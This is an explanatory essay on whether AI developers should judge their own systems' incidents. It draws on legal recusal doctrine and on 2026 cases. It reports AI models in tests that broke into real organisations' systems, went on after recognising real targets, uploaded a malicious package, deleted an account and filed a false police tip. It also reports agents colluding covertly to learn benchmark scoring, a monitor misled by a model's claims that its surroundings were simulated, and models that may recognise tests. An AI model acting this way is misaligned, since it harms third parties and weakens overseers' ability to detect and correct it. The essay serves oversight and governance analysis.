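# Should AI developers and states recuse themselves when judging their own systems' incidents?

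## What recusal is and why it is disputed

Recusal means withdrawing from a decision, by choice or under compulsion, because the decider has an interest in the outcome. The idea comes from the courts, where a judge who owns shares in one of the litigants should hand the case to a colleague. People disagree about whether it should extend to artificial intelligence (AI). When an AI system causes harm or exceeds its limits, the company or government that built it is often the first to decide what happened and how much it matters, even though it has money, reputation or authority at stake.

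A small case from 2026 shows the problem. On 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5, a model built by the American company Anthropic, filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a site where the public can send the Philadelphia police information about unsolved killings, falsely indicating that the sender might know something about one of the murders. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. Anthropic noticed on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Two days later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) said that this and other cases had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the delay "unacceptable" and said that their own safeguards had limited the impact but did "not diminish the seriousness"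 of the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

Anthropic and the police hardly disagree about the facts. The police found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. Anthropic noticed nothing for the first 72 of the 81 days between the tip and the warning. They disagree about how serious it was. Anthropic was comparing these cases with its models' earlier intrusions into outside computer systems, while the police were thinking of grieving families. Anthropic also left the affected organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to protect their systems. It gave less detail as a result, so outside readers had little evidence for judging whether "minimal" was accurate. The police were not neutral either, because they were the injured party and had their own safeguards to defend.

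### The basic terms

A developer is the company or public body that builds the AI system being judged, and an assessor is any person or body that judges it. In October 2026 Anthropic was both, which gave it a conflict of interest. A conflict of interest is a financial, institutional or personal stake that could bias a judgment, whether or not it does. Pointing one out is therefore not an accusation, and Anthropic may have been right about the impact.

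"Incident" is harder to define. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions now in use and finds that they differ on whether near misses count. The European Union's AI Act limits a "serious incident" to events that lead to actual harm, such as a death, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental-rights law. The AI Incident Database, a public archive, also includes near harm. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, mostly requires death, injury or catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls, if this materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The Philadelphia tip could reasonably be included in the database but almost certainly falls outside both laws.

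The definition of an incident matters for recusal because the developer usually applies it first. Sidhu and colleagues found that most regulations and standards give the main responsibility for monitoring to the organisations that develop or deploy the system. If the developer decides that an event was not an incident, others may never learn of that decision. The wide definition is the useful one here. It counts an event as an incident if an AI system caused harm, nearly did, or acted outside its authorised limits.

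Assessors also judge systems before anything has gone wrong. The developer normally writes the safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) used roughly this form to argue that the company's deployed models carried a very low but not negligible risk of contributing to catastrophe through their own misaligned actions. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by its own staff and one by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

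A compliance assessment is narrower and determines only whether a developer followed a particular rule, which may be a law or a policy the developer wrote for itself. By May 2025, twelve companies had published policies of their own, known as safety frameworks. A company can comply fully with a weak framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish a review of compliance from a review of adequacy, which assesses whether the framework and the way the company applies it are good enough to control the risk.

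### Four stages of a judgment

Judging an incident involves gathering the facts, explaining the cause, ruling on fault or safety, and choosing a remedy. A rule can bar a party from one of these tasks and still allow it to do another. Modern courts let a criminal defendant testify, call experts and plead for a lighter sentence, but not serve as judge or juror. Roman law may have been stricter. In the Theodosian Code, the ban on judging one's own case seems to have grown out of a rule that nobody could testify for himself.

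For AI, excluding the developer from fact-gathering would be self-defeating. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists what an investigator is likely to need: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools the system used. Developers and deployers hold most of that, just as the Philadelphia police held the records that showed what had happened to the tip. But developers and deployers do not hold everything. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

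A developer that explains the cause of its own system's incident can start to act as a judge as well as a witness. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its October report to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation places the cause in the model, but an investigator could just as well blame the Philadelphia tip on the test, which sent a model to randomly chosen live websites with instructions to do things there. The choice between these explanations largely settles who was careless, so a developer that controls the explanation has already influenced the ruling.

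The ruling in this case was the word "minimal". As a remedy, Anthropic shut down the testing process, added a validation step and cut off Claude's internet access during internal tests. Nobody else could have done this as fast, and it would be perverse to make a developer wait for permission to switch something off. But Anthropic also decides when to restore the access, which it said would stay off until it had confirmed that its own monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Stopping a test in an emergency and certifying that it is safe to resume are both remedies, but the case for outside judgment is much stronger for the certification.

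### The principle and its two grounds

Lawyers call the rule against judging one's own case *nemo iudex in sua causa*. It appears in the Code of the Roman emperor Justinian. Its leading precedent in English common law is Dr Bonham's Case of 1610, in which Chief Justice Edward Coke objected to a college of physicians having the power to fine and imprison unlicensed practitioners. Coke held that the college's censors were "judges, ministers, and parties" all at once.

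One reason for the rule is actual bias. James Madison, defending the proposed United States Constitution, argued that a man's interest in his own cause "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". The other reason is trust. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that an arbitrator who stands to gain from one side's victory has in effect taken a bribe, even if an unavoidable one, and that nobody can be obliged to trust him. Hobbes also argued from equality that if one party may judge, so may the other. By that reasoning, the Philadelphia police had as good a claim as Anthropic to make the final judgment.

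English courts came to treat the loss of trust as sufficient reason for recusal. In 1852 the House of Lords held that Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, should not have sat in a canal company's case because he owned shares in the company, though nobody suggested that the shares had influenced him. The saying that justice must be seen to be done comes from a 1923 case, in which the High Court quashed a motorcyclist's conviction for dangerous driving because the magistrates' clerk belonged to a law firm acting against the motorcyclist over the same accident.

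The two grounds, bias and trust, call for different evidence. If bias were the only worry, a developer could answer it with a record of past findings that matched those of outsiders who saw the same material. Such a record does less to earn trust, because a correct ruling reassures only people who can tell that it is correct. Homewood and colleagues describe an information gap between the people who carry out a safety framework and practically everyone else, including the company's own board, and note that outsiders may doubt the reliability of an internal review. The legal essay *Administrative Law Values III* quotes a distinction between impartiality, which is how a tribunal approaches a case, and independence, which is the structure that secures impartiality, both in the public's eyes and in the tribunal's own mind. By this distinction, a developer's investigators can be impartial but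 cannot be independent of the developer.

### Vermeule's objection

Adrian Vermeule, a law professor at Harvard, makes the best-developed attack on the principle in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), where he calls it a misleading half-truth. He points out that American public law routinely breaks it. Legislators in many states draw their own districts and set their own pay, and federal agencies decide cases they brought themselves, under rules they wrote.

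Sometimes no impartial judge exists. Whoever has the final say on the limits of everyone's power also decides the limits of their own, and transferring the final say to another body gives that body the same conflict. Courts acknowledge this problem through the rule of necessity, which lets a conflicted judge hear a case when nobody else can. In other cases, a formally impartial body exists but politicians undermine it. In 2011, Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the chair of the independent commission that drew the state's electoral districts, whom the governor accused of favouring the other party.

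In other cases an impartial judge is available but costs too much. Vermeule gives the everyday example of a local tennis tournament, where players call their own lines in the early rounds because referees are expensive. This works up to a point because each player depends on the other's honesty at the next shot, but the calls become more self-serving as the match goes on. An AI developer judging its own incident lacks even that restraint, because it has no opponent making calls in return. Outside judgment of AI companies also carries a security risk in addition to the financial cost. Homewood and colleagues describe an insider at Amazon Web Services who spotted a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to get at the bank Capital One's data.

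Vermeule gives more space to three less obvious costs. The first is lost expertise, because people with a stake in a question tend to know the most about it and have the most reason to learn more. The Supreme Court relied on similar reasoning in *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), when it allowed a state medical board to investigate doctors and then rule on the charges. The argument applies to AI with very little change.

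The argument from independence applies less well to companies, because a company's freedom from outside rulings mostly protects the company, while a legislature's independence protects the public from domination by some other power. At the convention that drafted the U.S. Constitution in 1787, Madison thought it indecent for members of Congress to set their own pay and improper to let the states set it. "Those who pay are the masters of those who are paid," Alexander Hamilton said, and the convention let Congress set its own pay.

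Vermeule also considers energy, a term he borrows from Hamilton for how much an institution gets done. A self-interested body may do useful work that a disinterested one would never start. Anthropic, for instance, widened the search for its models' intrusions to about 481 million transcripts, which no outsider was in a position to do. A company that expected an unfriendly judge to review every discovery might look less hard. But the same episode also counts against this argument, because the prospect of an outside reader led the company to do more. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company's first search missed a set of transcripts, including one that recorded a further intrusion, and staff came across the set while assembling material to share with METR.

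Vermeule concludes that it is never enough to object that a decision-maker has a conflict of interest. One must also ask whether the conflict can be avoided and, if so, whether avoiding it would do more good than harm. That seems right, but it does not show that developers should judge themselves. Vermeule acknowledges that nobody can weigh the good against the harm in the abstract.

### Limiting the exclusion to the ruling

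Most of these drawbacks come from excluding the interested party entirely, and recusal need not go that far. Some of Vermeule's examples point to a narrower rule. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs American federal agencies, lets an agency both prosecute and decide a case, but requires different staff to do the two jobs at the lower levels. Each house of Congress decides whether to expel a member, and by custom the member in question does not vote, so the house loses one vote but keeps its independence and its knowledge of the case.

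Under a rule like that, Anthropic would still have searched its logs, stopped the test, explained how it worked and proposed a fix, but somebody else would have decided whether the impact was minimal and whether 72 days was an acceptable time to notice. The rule applies Vermeule's method more than it refutes Vermeule's argument, since *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* recommends some of each value over all of one. Vermeule also points to protections that leave the judge in place, such as the two-thirds majority the Constitution requires to expel a member of Congress.

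The narrower rule also has weaknesses. Congress exempted the heads of agencies from the separation of staff, so they can rule on cases they told subordinates to bring. The Supreme Court has upheld this arrangement, mainly for the sake of expertise. With AI, the trouble starts before the ruling, with the evidence. If the developer picks which logs to keep and hand over, and the assessor cannot interpret them without help, the outsider's ruling may only repeat the developer's view while appearing independent. That could be worse than open self-judgment, because readers would be less on their guard. Excluding a developer from the ruling therefore makes sense only alongside a duty to preserve the evidence and hand it over, much as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends. Even then, the duty covers only incidents that somebody has found, and a developer can still choose not to look for them.

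### Five questions for any recusal rule

Courts, companies and international bodies mean such different things by recusal that a reader can learn little about what a rule does from the word alone. The answers to five questions are much more informative.

1. What triggers recusal? It may be a shareholding, being a party to the dispute, or the mere appearance of bias. If building the system is enough, the rule catches every developer every time.
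2. Who decides that it applies? If the conflicted party does, the original problem comes back one step earlier.
3. What does the rule exclude the party from? It might cover all four stages or only the ruling. In a body that votes, it may take the form of obligatory abstention, a rule that a party to a dispute may not vote on it.
4. Who replaces the party? A substitute, the person or body that takes a recused decider's place, may know too little, or may depend on the same party for pay or access.
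5. Who can block the result? Blocking power is any means of stopping a decision. The plainest is a veto, the power of a single member to defeat a decision by voting against it, but refusing access, withdrawing funds or declining to appoint members can work just as well. A party may lose its vote and keep all of these. Much then depends on the default outcome, meaning what happens if the deciding body reaches no decision. If the system simply stays in use, a developer gains as much from deadlock as from a ruling in its favour.

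## How AI companies judged their own models' intrusions in 2026

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic explained how its models came to break into other organisations' computers, and six weeks later it published a different explanation. On 21 July its competitor OpenAI had disclosed that several OpenAI models escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records for similar incidents two days later.

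Anthropic had found three cases by the next day. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, a Claude model in each case was trying to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information, a standard exercise called capture the flag. The model was told it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that supplied the test environment. The model ended up inside a real organisation's systems. Anthropic stopped its cybersecurity tests on the day the search began, and on 27 July it notified Irregular and the organisations. It reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

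The July search covered 141,006 test runs but missed some transcripts. Those transcripts, found in August, recorded a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January. On 9 September, Anthropic reported the results of a subsequent, wider search of 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four intrusions and no others "of similar or worse severity".

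A Claude model did much of the judging of other Claude models. It found all four known cases, which counts in its favour. But when Anthropic ran an existing monitor, also built on Claude, on the intrusion that worried the company most, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. This was because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. Once the researchers removed the model's written reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

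### How the explanation changed

In July Anthropic judged the intrusions "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a test, and an alignment failure is when a model behaves in ways its developer did not intend. The models had been told in their instructions that they were offline, so Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to treat real systems as part of the exercise.

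By 9 September the company had found two faults in the models, which it called biased reasoning (reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task).

This change was limited, because Anthropic added a second cause without dropping the first. In July it had already written that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, and that the conduct of Claude Mythos 5 fell "short of ideal behavior". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, took an intermediate position, blaming a failure of operational security and both faults in the models. In September the company still called the configuration error the proximate cause and still believed that properly sealed tests would have prevented all the intrusions.

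Anthropic's mistake in July was to accept the models' own accounts of what they believed. In September it wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". By then its researchers had run experiments on the Mythos 5 case, in which the model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository and 15 outside systems installed it. They showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the intrusion separately, without the preceding history, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the intrusion, the model had clearly reached that conclusion about 1% of the time.

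The researchers also replayed key moments with stronger hints that the internet was real. Mythos 5 acknowledged more often that it might be, but carried on about as often as before. It abandoned the planned upload only when the researchers inserted an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of the replays. This does not settle what the model believed, and Anthropic acknowledged that its researchers sometimes disagreed about such questions. But the July explanation depends on the false belief having driven the behaviour, which the replays make hard to maintain.

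A second part of the July account now looks weaker. Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism" partly because its newest model, an internal research model, stopped its attack once it realised the target was real. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs. The original outcome therefore looks more like luck than progress, although the model might have stopped later in some of the other runs.

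Anthropic's account of the facts also changed slightly. In July it said that Opus 4.7 had stolen credentials and accessed a database with several hundred rows of real data. In September it added that the model had deleted a user's account, which is a different kind of harm to the affected organisation.

### What only Anthropic could find out

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted targets, and counted how often each model took a severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

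These rates are weak evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use. The software that ran the simulation was designed to provoke bad behaviour, and the newer models took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. Anthropic warned readers about both problems.

It also presented the results, correctly, as an improvement on Mythos 5. However, the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 took severely harmful actions in only 21% and 22% of runs in the same test. The gap between these and the newer models may be due to chance, and Anthropic cautioned against ranking models too finely on this evidence. But an outside assessor might well have begun by noting, from the same data, that the newest models did no better than models from two generations back.

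Training records showed that Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with some early exercises that rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its task, and one without them. The version without the exercises did slightly worse on the company's alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable, and Anthropic released it. The company now calls removing the exercises "a mistake stemming from imperfect information" and thinks the decision probably contributed to the model's misalignment.

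An outsider would probably not have known to ask whether a second version existed. This is the best evidence in the episode for Vermeule's point about expertise. Anthropic also published something that made one of its own commercial decisions look bad, which counts against the simplest form of the bias objection.

### Haste or bias

A sceptic would answer that Anthropic corrected itself only after its first account had influenced readers. Anthropic published the July post while interest in the OpenAI break-in was fresh, and ended it with a list of ways in which its own case was "quite different". Two of the differences listed were that the newest model had stopped and that Anthropic had found its intrusions through a "proactive review", though by its own account the review was a response to OpenAI's disclosure.

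Anthropic gives a more innocent reason for the error. It says it wanted to disclose quickly and had time only for a preliminary analysis. This is plausible, because the company published a week after starting its search, and some of its later errors went against its own interest. Its September post at first overstated how long the malicious package had been available and how many systems the research model had entered, and Anthropic corrected both the next day. We can't tell from one episode whether haste or self-interest produced the July explanation. Haste would have pushed Anthropic in the same direction as self-interest, because a company with no time to look beyond what its model wrote will tend to repeat the model's excuse.

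But only part of the post was urgent. The affected organisations had to learn what had happened to their systems, and other AI companies needed to know what to search for, but neither needed a verdict on whether the models were misaligned. Anthropic could have published the same facts on 30 July, listed the possible causes and left the classification open until it or someone else had done the replays. Legal reporting deadlines would make it more useful to separate the facts from the classification, since a company that must report within days will usually have logs by then but not a tested explanation.

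The facts reported in July mostly held up, with the deleted account as the main exception, but the developer reversed its judgment of them after about a month. That fits the narrower rule of recusal, under which the developer gathers the evidence and someone else judges it. However, this is only one case, and the developer reversed its own ruling before any outsider reported.

### The agreement with METR

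Anthropic promised an outside review from the start. In July it said it was talking to METR about access to all the transcripts and the relevant models, and by 9 September the two had signed an agreement. METR is to investigate all four intrusions independently. According to Anthropic, METR may see transcripts from outside the period of the intrusions and may question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information with it. The first term is eight weeks, and both sides must agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary, but it can still refuse an extension.

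Anthropic's description does not cover who controls redaction and publication, and its other dealings with METR in the same months give mixed evidence on this. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it, but did neither.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), the team has six members and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Even so, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence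 they had found most informative, saying that it was protecting information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had removed evidence.

If the incident investigation ran on similar terms, readers might learn whether METR agreed with Anthropic about Mythos 5 but be unable to check METR's reasons. That would reduce bias somewhat but do less to increase trust.

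The eight weeks, counted from the September announcement, ended on 4 November. As of 23 November, METR's list of updates had no report on the intrusions. The list also omits METR's August investigation at OpenAI, so the absence isn't conclusive. But without a published METR finding to compare with Anthropic's account, nobody can yet say whether the two differ.

METR's suitability as a substitute is also in dispute. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

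Anthropic's own criteria focus on money. An evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR looks fairly strong financially. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months, partly to pay for investigating incidents. But an evaluator with outside funding still needs the company to grant it access, and if it wants to be invited back, it has a reason to be tactful. Gyges has the stronger argument about authority. The case about social ties is harder to judge, because the people who understand these systems well enough to investigate them mostly know each other.

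### OpenAI brought in outsiders sooner

OpenAI's incident was larger, and METR reported on it faster. METR published its findings on 26 August, 36 days after the company's disclosure, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a secondary account. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment. They found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unsanctioned message board, and that 700 had taken part in the attack. The agents were apparently trying to learn how a cybersecurity benchmark scored their answers.

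Readers therefore had an outsider's explanation of the OpenAI case within about five weeks. Anthropic had published three versions of its own explanation by the time it announced a signed agreement with METR. However, six days is a short time to understand 70,000 messages, and Anthropic's terms allow much more. Anthropic's staff probably also did more thorough experiments on their own models than a visiting team could have done in a week.

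Anthropic found no sign that its models had tried to conceal what they did in the four intrusions, but it looked mostly in transcripts. Its search through 481 million transcripts is only as reliable as the transcripts are accurate, and noze reports that 7% of those METR examined at OpenAI were spoofed.

According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that companies systematically log such incidents and investigate the causes of the worst ones in more depth. Independent researchers would ideally conduct these investigations, or at least review them. OpenAI's arrangement was closer to an independent investigation, while Anthropic's has so far been closer to an internal one with independent review, which is still to come.

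### The October website report

Anthropic's wide search evidently did not uncover the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which staff noticed nineteen days after the company published the search's reassuring result. The transcript may have been outside the 481 million searched, or the scan may have missed it. The tip may also have counted as too minor, since Anthropic was reporting on cases about as severe as a break-in or worse. Setting a threshold like "similar or worse severity" is itself a judgment about which incidents to report, and readers don't learn about those that fall below it.

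Anthropic was also slower to notify the people affected. In July it contacted the organisations three days after finding the intrusions, but it took nine days to contact the police after noticing the tip. The police complained of a delay of more than two months, objecting mainly to the failure to detect the tip, which no rule about who judges would have fixed. Outside judgment could have changed the nine-day wait and the decision to describe the impact as minimal before the public had heard from the police.

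### The five questions applied to Anthropic

No rule required recusal in any of these cases. Anthropic chose to invite METR after a competitor's disclosure had made the subject hard to avoid, and chose which incidents to hand over. The agreement it announced in September covers the four intrusions. The public learned of the website actions a month later, and Anthropic judged those itself.

The arrangement also did not exclude Anthropic from any stage of the judgment. Before METR had reported anything, Anthropic had gathered the facts, explained the cause, ruled on severity and chosen the remedies. METR is therefore more an additional assessor than a substitute. Anthropic discovered the missed transcripts while preparing material for METR, which suggests that an additional assessor can still be valuable. But if METR disagrees with Anthropic's ruling, it has to overturn a decision that has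 already been made.

Anthropic can still block scrutiny by declining to extend the investigation or to offer access next time, and it may also control redactions. It has not visibly used any of these powers against the incident investigation. Because employees are free to speak to METR, Anthropic is less able to block scrutiny through silence, which is one of the most effective ways to do it.

The default outcome most clearly favours Anthropic. If METR never publishes its review, the tests will continue and Anthropic's September account will stand. By 31 August, Anthropic had resumed its cybersecurity tests, including those that outside partners run, although it had not finished its own assessment of the models and METR's review was still only planned. Anthropic had added monitoring that can halt a test in progress and set stricter conditions for the partners, and it kept some high-risk training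 exercises on hold.

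## Outside reviewers and safety committees at AI companies

METR had published nothing on Anthropic's intrusions by late November 2026, but it had finished several reviews of the company's safety cases. It could criticise Anthropic's arguments but had no power to stop anything. OpenAI has given that power to a committee of its own nonprofit's board.

### METR's 2025 review

The first review covered Anthropic's pilot sabotage report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which Anthropic had already released. Anthropic argued that the risk was very low because the models were unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during them, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It then went through nine ways a model might do damage, such as poisoning the training data of its successors.

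According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), a small METR team began work on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave it the full draft of the risk report. The team also received a draft review by Anthropic's stress-testing team, samples from earlier alignment tests, and the evidence behind an earlier internal ruling that Opus 4 fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy. It could question Anthropic's staff in a shared chat channel.

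Anthropic cut some technical details from the public version, mainly about how it filters data, trains models and changes them between generations. METR confirmed that Anthropic marked each cut where it occurred. METR thought the cuts were justified on balance, since the details could plausibly help competitors. The only cut details that mattered to its assessment were how much computing power had gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR could not directly verify the computing estimates.

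The most useful part of the process was a list of assumptions that METR asked Anthropic to confirm. One was that nobody had penalised the model for writing down thoughts about deception or other misbehaviour. A model penalised for this may stop writing such thoughts down but still have them, which makes its written reasoning poor evidence of what it will do. Anthropic at first answered that there had been negligible training pressure on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The wrong answer seems to have come from a miscommunication inside the company. Anthropic rechecked it only because METR asked a follow-up question, but only Anthropic could find the right answer.

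METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to catch any misrepresentation. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one employee. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but a single interview offers little reassurance.

METR agreed that the risk was low but had three significant and nine minor objections to the final draft, down from six significant and seventeen minor in an earlier one. Its main worry was that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals almost instinctively, without spelling them out, and might recognise a test without writing that it had. Clean test results would then be weaker evidence than Anthropic thought. METR considered this unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models, and thought Opus 4 was too limited to pose a significant sabotage risk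 in any case.

When METR published the review, it warned that it had taken many of Anthropic's claims on good faith and that its methods would not hold up against a developer trying to game them. That is a large limitation for a reviewer meant to judge in the developer's place. The process did work as a check on honest mistakes, catching one serious error that was apparently unintentional.

### The 2026 reviews

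METR reached a similar verdict on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, with stronger objections. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR received the full report, including five passages missing from the public version, and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It thought publishing the five passages would have some downside for Anthropic and tell the public little about the risk, although part of one passage could have been published with little downside.

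METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough, because the model might know when it was being tested and because it sometimes misbehaved in ways the tests had missed. METR also found little evidence setting an upper limit on what the model could do; Anthropic had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's tests.

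METR added that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That reassurance looks weaker now, because Anthropic discovered only in August that an early version of the model had broken into an outside organisation's systems during a test in January. METR was writing about public use, so its statement was accurate as far as anyone knows. But a reviewer who treats the absence of incidents as evidence relies on the developer having looked for them. In October 2025, METR had recommended that Anthropic put more effort into collecting and documenting incidents and share them with reviewers.

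The survey came up again in May, when METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so it covered employees who thought the chance was 40% as well as those who thought it was zero. Five of the 16 participants initially chose something else, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) records that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR expected Anthropic to correct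 this.

METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion because of METR's own tests and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field. This verdict is reasonable, but it would be hard to act on in a system where it had consequences. Anthropic would fail if developers had to prove their models safe, but pass if reviewers had to find a danger. Nobody had to choose between these standards, because the model was already on the market and METR had no authority over it.

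Anthropic also kept a general right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews. It did not use the veto, and METR changed only the wording of one minor point, to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model. METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the company to redactions. In the meantime, it published two reviews of each report, one of the version it first received and one that took account of Anthropic's revisions. Readers can compare the two to see which claims Anthropic changed after METR objected.

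In all of these reviews, Anthropic chose the argument and METR responded to it. METR came closer to making its own judgment in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI covering February and March 2026. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR itself assessed the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would go rogue, and stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

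### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made it an independent oversight body later that year. Zico Kolter, who leads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The Decoder listed the other members at the time as Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had left the committee. In a statement on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had authority to delay a release until safety concerns were resolved.

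The committee's current terms come from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders, and left its nonprofit in control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object in return for several commitments.

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) places the committee under the nonprofit and confirms that the committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release to proceed. The corporation must sign a contract giving the committee an effective right of approval over the corporation's safety and security actions. When deciding such matters, committee members and the corporation's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, to ensure that artificial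 general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests. OpenAI must notify the attorney general before making any material change to the committee's authority.

The chair cannot be a director of the corporation, but can attend its board meetings and receive the same information as its directors. Within a year of the restructuring, at least one other director must serve only on the nonprofit's board. Delaware likewise required two such directors, counting the chair, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

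These terms make the chair fairly independent of the corporation but do much less for the rest of the committee. Fortune (2025) reported that the other three members were also on OpenAI's board in November 2025, when the nonprofit and the corporation had the same directors apart from Kolter. A member could therefore be deciding whether to delay a product that, as a director of the corporation, they wanted to succeed. A recusal rule would make that member withdraw. The California terms instead require the member to ignore the conflict, with annual training on how to do so. The corporation must also have a majority of independent directors, but its own board decides who counts as independent.

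No outright halt to a release appears to be on the public record, but there is evidence of delays. According to Fortune, Kolter declined in 2025 to say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He later testified in Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit against OpenAI, that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", as quoted by Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group critical of the restructuring. Its requests for more information had held up other releases. Kolter also testified that the company had not pushed back.

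The two delays partly answer an objection that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported from a critic named Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. But nobody outside OpenAI knows which models the delays affected, how long they lasted or what the committee was worried about. If OpenAI has never resisted the committee, the committee's power to impose a delay against the company's wishes is also untested.

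The Hugging Face break-in exposed a different gap, because the models were still in testing and no release was involved. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that it did not have to be stopped, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July after repairing a server that the agents had crashed. The committee's remit covers the development of models as well as their release, so it may have had the power to intervene. But a committee like this can rule only on what the company brings to it, and it is not publicly known whether anyone told this one. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee the company's investigation, but its members are part-time and there is no public sign that they have dedicated staff.

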